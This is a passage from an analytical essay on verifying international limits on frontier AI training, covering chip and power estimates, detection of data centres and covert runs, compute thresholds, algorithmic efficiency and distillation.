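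By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but none of it is binding until they accept the whole document. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and a long-running dispute over trade continued. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments want easier access to materials and technology, while others defend their right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that the whole process might collapse without one.

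Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would serve better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice, because it bans the use of biological weapons and investigating alleged attacks would fall within its scope. Investigators would then start from an outbreak instead of having to find a plant, but they could act only after people had fallen ill. They might also struggle to show that the disease was not natural, given that the Sverdlovsk leak took 15 years to explain fully.

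The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Any report the group adopts will go to a review conference in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the proposed verification group could then take until the next one, due in 2032, to deliver its own recommendations.

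## How many chips a frontier training run needs

A training run resembles an enrichment plant more than a culture of microbes. Each chip, like each centrifuge, does roughly the same amount of work every second, so n = Q / (r × T) applies almost unchanged. The number of chips depends mostly on Q, and advocates of limits on training have proposed values of Q that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Who is asking for limits

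In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes that AI companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

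Evaluators can check a company's conduct without counting chips, but only if the company lets them in. A government worried about a rival's secret project has to look for the project itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a draft treaty for that situation. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably kill everyone.

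MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. H100-equivalents count chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100, so that different chips can be added up. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's, and four of them set a ceiling on training compute. The other three ceilings are much higher than MIRI's, with one at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two at 10<sup>27</sup>.

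### From FLOP to megawatts

Suppose the ceiling is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and a violator wants to reach it in 90 days with H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

n = 10<sup>27</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 320,000 chips

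According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). At that rate the violator needs some 420 MW, or roughly 450 MW with a small allowance for other computing equipment. The research group Epoch AI, in its *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres, assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 40% at peak.

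The table repeats the calculation for lower ceilings and for a violator willing to wait a year. The power figures are based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip and exclude cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | H100s for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 110 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
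| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 0.45 MW | 79 | 0.11 MW |

The runs in the top and bottom rows would need very different buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for the largest run would cost around $10 billion and those for the smallest around $10 million, a roughly thousandfold difference. The dispute over the IAEA's significant quantity concerned a factor of eight, and even that changed the size of an enrichment plant considerably.

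MIRI's limit of 16 chips makes more sense in this light, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The two proposals with a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP guard against patient violators by capping a cluster's speed as well as the total compute. One sets the speed cap at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the peak output of 100,000 H100s, and the other at a tenth of that. At 40% of peak, a cluster at the higher cap would take nine and a half months to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and one at the lower cap would take almost eight years.

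A slow training run is probably less attractive than a slow bomb programme, because a model that takes several years to train may be obsolete when it is finished, while a bomb that takes ten years to build still works.

Better machines matter more. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 performs nearly twice as many operations per second. If the chips still achieve 40% of their peak, the 90-day run at the top of the table needs only about 160,000 H100s. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, imply about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. Together, these changes cut the power for the run from 450 MW to about 130 MW.

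### The largest runs and sites in 2026

*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run on record, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 follows at about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and xAI's Grok 3 at about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. All three models came out in 2025. Developers have probably exceeded these figures since, because they now have far more chips in one place.

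The formula fits the Grok 4 estimate reasonably well. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025, and with the assumptions in the table, that many chips would take ten weeks to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The three sites with the most power capacity in November 2026 were Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses (about 1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW) and Abilene (824 MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a site in Wisconsin in 2028.

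Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, partly because it started with sites there. It estimated that Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei, China, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. It expected a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, to reach 490,000 by October, and one that OpenAI will use in the United Arab Emirates to reach two million by 2028. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore not cover some sites that could soon host a 10<sup>27</sup> run.

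The largest sites have, or nearly have, a million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a month at 16-bit precision. Such a site is comparable to Iran's stock of 60% uranium, because its owner can assemble nearly everything needed for a violation openly and for lawful purposes. The 2025 version of *An International Agreement* concedes that breakout might be too fast if countries keep their chips. If they dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The paper still lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and it relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty.

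### What a data centre gives away

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends focusing verification on computing power, partly because large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, although each of the observable signs of a large data centre can mislead.

| Signature | What outsiders may notice | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A substation, gas turbines, steady demand in utility records | Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power |
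| Cooling | Cooling towers, or rows of units with fans on top | Some designs have no visible cooling equipment |
| Construction | Cleared land, new roofs, permits for backup generators | Plans change, and many local governments publish no permits |
| Networking | Orders for the equipment that links the chips | Very little of it is visible outside the building |
| Chip purchases | Sales records and company accounts | The buyer may not be the user, and the records may not give a location |

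Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre by its combination of cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation. Its searches usually start with a public clue. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. It then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

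Epoch AI can also estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But it once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Its estimates of the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Amazon's standard building is harder to assess because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

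In late 2025 the database kept by Epoch AI, a private group working mainly from public sources, covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. The rest may be uncounted rather than hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of roughly 100 MW or more that opened in 2024 or later.

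Construction also gives some warning. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. An observer who notices a large data centre when builders clear the ground might therefore have almost as much time as governments had at Fordow, where enrichment began a little over two years after the site was exposed.

### Looking for an undeclared site

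Unlike most owners of large data centres, a violator would not announce its site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW.

A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

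The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this was a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are of limited help to inspectors. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW but could not tell from its size what the customer was doing. A 2023 estimate, which probably missed some, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw hundreds of megawatts. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could withhold. The government might also generate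 its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which would be enough for the 130 MW version of the largest run.

A data centre that generated its power secretly would still turn practically all of it into heat. The reactor that makes one bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off about 25 MW. The 10<sup>27</sup> run gives off at least five times as much, and the 10<sup>26</sup> run between half and twice as much as the reactor, depending on the chips. A 10<sup>24</sup> run on 79 H100s takes a year and uses about as much power as the centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium in that time.

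However, data centres produce more heat per square metre than centrifuge plants. Koopmanschap and Barten's example produces about 5,000 watts, half as much as the old gaseous-diffusion plants and about 30 times as much as centrifuge plants. A small amount of heat is easier to hide than a large amount, but a violator cannot make a data centre's heat resemble a restaurant's unless the training run is very small or the chips are very spread out.

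Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can fully rule out a secret facility, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it would be difficult to conceal. They use sales to set a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the others probably belong to smaller, identifiable firms, which leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for. If one violator had all of these, which is unlikely, they would be enough for three 10<sup>27</sup> runs at once.

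Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more sceptical about satellite detection. They argue that a verification system must meet several goals, including finding undeclared clusters, because a violator will exploit whichever goal is least well met. They treat satellite images and open sources as supplements, since a determined state could put a data centre underground, under water or in a building disguised as something else. But hiding a site takes money and accomplices, which helps verifiers. Few companies have built an underwater data centre, for example, and one of their employees might talk.

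They propose relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards, protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check the layout of known data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. The emphasis on people fits the nuclear record, in which informants exposed more secret plants than satellites did. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, not counting those who built the data centres. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer researchers who could expose it, though it would still need builders and maintenance staff.

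### One to three suppliers

Outsiders may find it easier to follow the chips than to find the building. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. (The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of governments that coordinate their nuclear export rules.)

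Koopmanschap and Barten identify the few companies that AI chip production depends on. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging for AI chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could therefore monitor a handful of factories, and governments could stop production in the worst case.

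Belfield compares finished goods in one industry with production steps in another, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The difference in difficulty of production is more convincing. According to Kemp, nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge by themselves, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

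One weakness of chip accounting is the stock that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking new chips is not enough, even if they soon outnumber existing ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They propose that intelligence and police agencies trace existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and informants. A country's initial declaration of its chips would be the hardest part to check, much as Syria's declaration was for chemical weapons.

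The other problem is a rival supply chain. China's Huawei already designs AI chips, so Chinese factories would have to accept inspectors too. Getting their agreement is more a political problem than a technical one, at least while there are few such factories.

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear inspections gives fairly encouraging evidence that governments could accept such a system. They would have to reveal where their data centres are, but they have already agreed to do the same for nuclear sites. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. The first system also wouldn't have to be strong. Nuclear safeguards initially covered only research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

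All of this depends on preparation, so Baker wants affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the code and data on them, and a limited inspection system that governments can expand quickly. Baker warned that states would probably accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority. The appeals of July and September 2026 suggest that it is becoming a higher priority inside the AI companies, but they are weaker evidence about governments.

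### Runs spread over several sites

A developer can split a training run across several data centres that exchange results over long-distance links. This is usually somewhat less efficient, because the links are slower than those inside a building, but Baker and colleagues already refer to the "growing success" of decentralised training.

The possibility of splitting chips among smaller sites is a serious objection to any treaty that relies on spotting big buildings. A violator could divide 320,000 H100s among 32 sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what satellites can identify, or among 320 sites of 1,000, each with as much cooling equipment as a hospital. MIRI's *Summary*, a guide to Scher and Thiergart's work, warns that monitoring only large data centres would give cheaters a reason to split their chips up this way.

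MIRI proposes tracking chips instead of data centres. Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and increases it if slower links leave chips idle some of the time. The violator still has to get the chips from the same few suppliers and find the same total power, and has more buildings, contracts and staff to keep secret. As with small enrichment plants, splitting helps the violator only if small sites are disproportionately hard to notice. The 10 MW limit suggests that this is true for satellites, but sales records don't depend on the size of the site.

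Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. That definition is sensible for a list of sites, but in a treaty it would miss a training run split between two cities. Baker and colleagues count thousands of high-end chips under one owner's control as a single large cluster, wherever they are. They prefer to count computing power rather than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no space.

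Counting chips becomes harder as the ceiling falls. A 90-day run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs 320 H100s, which could be split into 20 separate groups of 16. MIRI's draft would make the run illegal, but each group would be small enough to stay outside the monitored sites. Inspectors would have to notice that the groups had one owner or were working together. They would also have to track chips a few hundred at a time, when the uncertainty in the world total is around a million.

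Training on consumer hardware could be even harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis, and a registry of AI chips would not cover them. If developers learned to train dangerous models on thousands of home computers, satellites and sales records would be of little use. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers might help, because such a dispersed project would probably need many participants.

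### Where premises 2 and 3 hold

With a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, premise 2 holds comfortably in 2026. Even with newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run needs about 130 MW, and a one-year run needs more than 30 MW. Premise 3 also holds if the chips are all at one site. If they are spread across several sites, it holds only if somebody is counting chips, which no international body does yet.

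A ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> is borderline for satellite detection. A 90-day run on newer chips needs about 13 MW, just above the level at which satellites seem to work, and a violator willing to take a year could stay well below it. At 10<sup>24</sup>, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, premise 2 fails for outside observers, because a run needs only a few hundred chips, which fit in a handful of containers. The draft avoids depending on outside visibility by calling for nearly every AI chip to be in a monitored building, which is closer to the 1946 plan for uranium than to anything the IAEA does.

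These judgements will not last if developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. As it falls, inspectors must be able to find smaller clusters. At that rate, a capability that takes 320,000 H100s to train today would take 10,000 in a little over three years.

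## How much computation is too much

Physics limits the argument over how much plutonium is too much. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg may be several times what a modern bomb needs, but nobody can make a bomb from a few grams. No comparable law connects training compute with danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI researchers, admits that "nobody knows" what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities. Governments and campaigners have had to pick numbers anyway. Premise 1 therefore depends on what they hoped to catch and how long their numbers will keep catching it.

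### What the thresholds are for

The two best-known thresholds come from the European Union and the United States (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI used 10<sup>26</sup>, with a separate threshold for data centres capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also uses 10<sup>26</sup> (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). A bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October 2026 uses 10<sup>25</sup>, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

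| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Duties to assess and reduce risks and report incidents |
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Safety duties for the developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10<sup>25</sup> | Treatment as a frontier model |
| MIRI's draft treaty, new models | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban |
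| MIRI's draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10<sup>23</sup> | Ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty, smaller runs | 10<sup>22</sup> | Advance approval and monitoring |

The first four rules pick out models for closer attention. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. None of these laws treats a model just above the threshold as dangerous in itself. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo still expects the threshold to matter more than the wording suggests, because officials lack the resources to examine every model.

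MIRI's upper threshold bans any training run above it outright. The drafters deliberately set it low because they consider a threshold that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would cover new runs smaller than those behind models that anyone can already download. The drafters don't claim that those models are catastrophic, but they expect that by the time a treaty took effect, better methods would let developers get much more out of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

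The separate limit for existing models appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty that If Anyone Builds It published alongside a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. The limit covers post-training, which is any training after a model's main run, and counts all further work on models that predate the treaty. The reasoning resembles the concern about Iran's 60% uranium, because most of the computation has already been done when someone starts with a finished model. Fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

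David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects to 10<sup>25</sup> for nearly the opposite reason to MIRI's. He argues that a rule for a few frontier companies would end up covering startups as well. Leading models now take roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two sides want different things from a threshold. To single out the leading companies, it has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An arms-control treaty needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, so that it keeps catching the same level of danger. No government has yet adopted a threshold of this kind.

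### Better methods and better data

Every year developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, by improving its design, the training procedure or the data. Researchers measure how fast the required compute falls in two main ways. Some pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to those models' compute over time. Others fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and date. Both methods need figures for training compute, which many developers keep secret.

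*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives one of the newest estimates, which pools four earlier ones. Three of those concern training, but the main one measures the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so the pooled figure is an imperfect guide to training. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also looks at running models, finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of 3.

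*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate for training from a statistical model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gives a personal best guess that is meant to include post-training. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It fits lines to the models that used the least computation at each level of capability, then averages the slopes using weights the author chose by judgement.

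| Source | Fall in compute per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 60× | | 2 months |

Ho calls the evidence on how quickly training becomes more efficient "pretty shoddy". For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that efficiency improves 240-million-fold a year. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, and developers can tune models to do well on the benchmarks researchers use to compare them.

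An older figure from Epoch AI, a halving about every eight months, is near the slow end of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two others, of 6 and 7½ months. But one of those is a guess by Amodei and the other is the price-based estimate above, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

The catch-up figure may be the most relevant to a treaty, even though it is the most extreme. A violator seeking a capability that somebody else has already demonstrated can copy published methods and learn from existing models, but it would have less to copy if it wanted something new.

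### More computation at the time of use

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. This extra computation during use can replace some of the computation otherwise needed for training. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models matched the scores of other models on some science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, this gain was as large on some benchmarks as the one from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

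OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, and Epoch AI estimates the total at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore cover GPT-4.5 but miss GPT-5, which is more capable.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute rule applies to training and none imposes duties on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting both. This is hard because inference uses more compute with every question, long after training has ended, so there is no natural total to compare with a threshold.

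Inference scaling is a smaller problem for a treaty if a violator needs a lot of inference. Running a model for a long time on one question may take only a few chips, but a government that wants the model to do the work of thousands of researchers needs far more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring under MIRI's plan.

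### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save computation by training a model on a better model's outputs, a practice usually called distillation. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For comparison, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

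Ho, who also wrote that article, thinks distillation lets a company match a broad range of a stronger model's capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics. Smaller distilled models retain less of the stronger model's capabilities. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. Models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. A company that wants strong reasoning will probably also have to train its model by trial and error.

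Distillation mostly helps a violator catch up. It can't easily produce a model more capable than the best available teacher, so a government that wanted to get ahead of everyone else would still need a large training run. However, good teachers are easy to find. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Withholding a model or blocking suspicious customers would therefore delay a violator only briefly, unless companies also stopped publishing weights.

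The usual way of counting compute understates what distillation requires, because it includes the student's training but not the teacher's. A treaty could count both. But many developers now train small models partly on text from larger models, so a great many harmless models might then exceed the threshold.

### How fast a run could shrink

Suppose that these effects together halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months. That rate is an assumption, and anyone repeating the calculation should substitute the newest estimate. If the run takes 320,000 H100s today, as in the 90-day example for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, then after t months it takes

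n = 320,000 × 2<sup>−t/8</sup>

After two years, or three halvings, the run needs 40,000 chips drawing about 56 MW. After four years it needs 5,000 chips and 7 MW, and after six years 625 chips and less than 1 MW. The number of chips falls below 10,000, roughly the smallest site that satellites seem able to identify, after five halvings, or three years and four months.

A violator with newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic would reach that point sooner. The power needed for the same run would start at about 130 MW and fall below 10 MW in two and a half years. If the violator also trained for a year instead of 90 days, it would fall below 10 MW in a little over one year.

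The table repeats the basic calculation for other halving times.

| Halving time | Chips after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | Time until fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (low end of Tadepalli's range) | 139,000 | 61,000 | 26,000 | 8 years 4 months |
| 9 months (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 50,000 | 7,900 | 1,250 | 3 years 9 months |
| 8 months (the assumption above) | 40,000 | 5,000 | 625 | 3 years 4 months |
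| 3.6 months (Ho's guess) | 3,200 | 32 | Under 1 | 1 year 6 months |
| 2 months (MIRI) | 78 | Under 1 | Under 1 | 10 months |

The smallest entries extrapolate too far, because nobody has shown that a single chip could ever produce today's frontier capabilities. The number of chips needed must stop falling at some point, but researchers don't know where. Even the middle rows show a much faster change than in uranium enrichment, which took about 20 years to shrink from Oak Ridge to a plant the size of a cafeteria. For a dangerous capability, Premise 2 may hold comfortably when governments sign a treaty but stop holding within five years.

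### Following the threshold down

MIRI's treaty is the most detailed attempt to deal with this. Outside monitored sites, it allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents in the same place or networked to work together. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft explain the number. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Somebody outside the system could therefore carry out a run large enough to need approval, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

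That protection is much weaker for post-training. At the same speed, 16 H100s reach the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 73 days, so a group that downloaded a strong model could break the ban without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

The drafters at MIRI expect the treaty's limits to change. The head of the treaty's agency could lower a compute threshold or the permitted cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it, by simple majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The IAEA, by contrast, has kept its significant quantities since the 1970s, largely because lower ones would make inspections more expensive. MIRI's council would have a similar reason to hesitate, since every reduction would subject more hardware owners to the treaty's controls.

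It would also have to lower the limit often. If the need for compute keeps falling threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and less than a single chip after three. The notes to the draft suggest that the limit might have to drop to 8. If the need for compute halves every eight months, that cut would be enough for eight months.

Lower limits mean more places to inspect. Suppose that 1% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are in small clusters, and that each chip is equivalent to one H100.

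| Chips per cluster | Number of clusters |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 |
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 17 | About 12,000 |

Inspecting 12,000 clusters once a year would require about four times as many visits as the IAEA now makes for field verification. MIRI's plan avoids this by having owners move their chips into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to complete the move. Somebody would still have to find the clusters first. The plan leaves open whether this is feasible for sites with 1,000 chips, and predicts serious difficulty below 100.

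Under one option, countries would declare their computing sites in stages, starting with every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then every site above 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the rules to what others can check, as the 1963 test ban did by leaving out underground tests. But it would also give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

Even if the amount of compute needed stopped falling, a growing stock of chips could undermine an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A rival that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader paused, while one that began two years later would need only 5.7 months.

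In Gan's example, once the leader has less than 6.9 months to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. That happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact dates. An agreement that also limited new chips would presumably last longer.

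### Whether thresholds can keep up

Caputo argued in early 2025 that rules based on pre-training, the main training run, might soon lose much of their value. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest new models, good training text was running short, and progress was shifting towards reasoning. If pre-training no longer set the leaders apart, many more companies might reach the frontier. Caputo wanted regulators to require more transparency, look for new bottlenecks such as inference chips, and build up their own expertise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

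The worry that pre-training had stalled looks weaker now, because leading models take almost 50 times as much training compute as GPT-4 did, according to the figure in Sacks's complaint. But Caputo was right about reasoning, and GPT-5's position relative to the American thresholds is the kind of failure the paper predicted.

Regulators could test models instead of counting operations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three main frontier AI bills in Congress would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Tests measure danger more directly than operation counts do, but they can't reveal a rival's secret training run.

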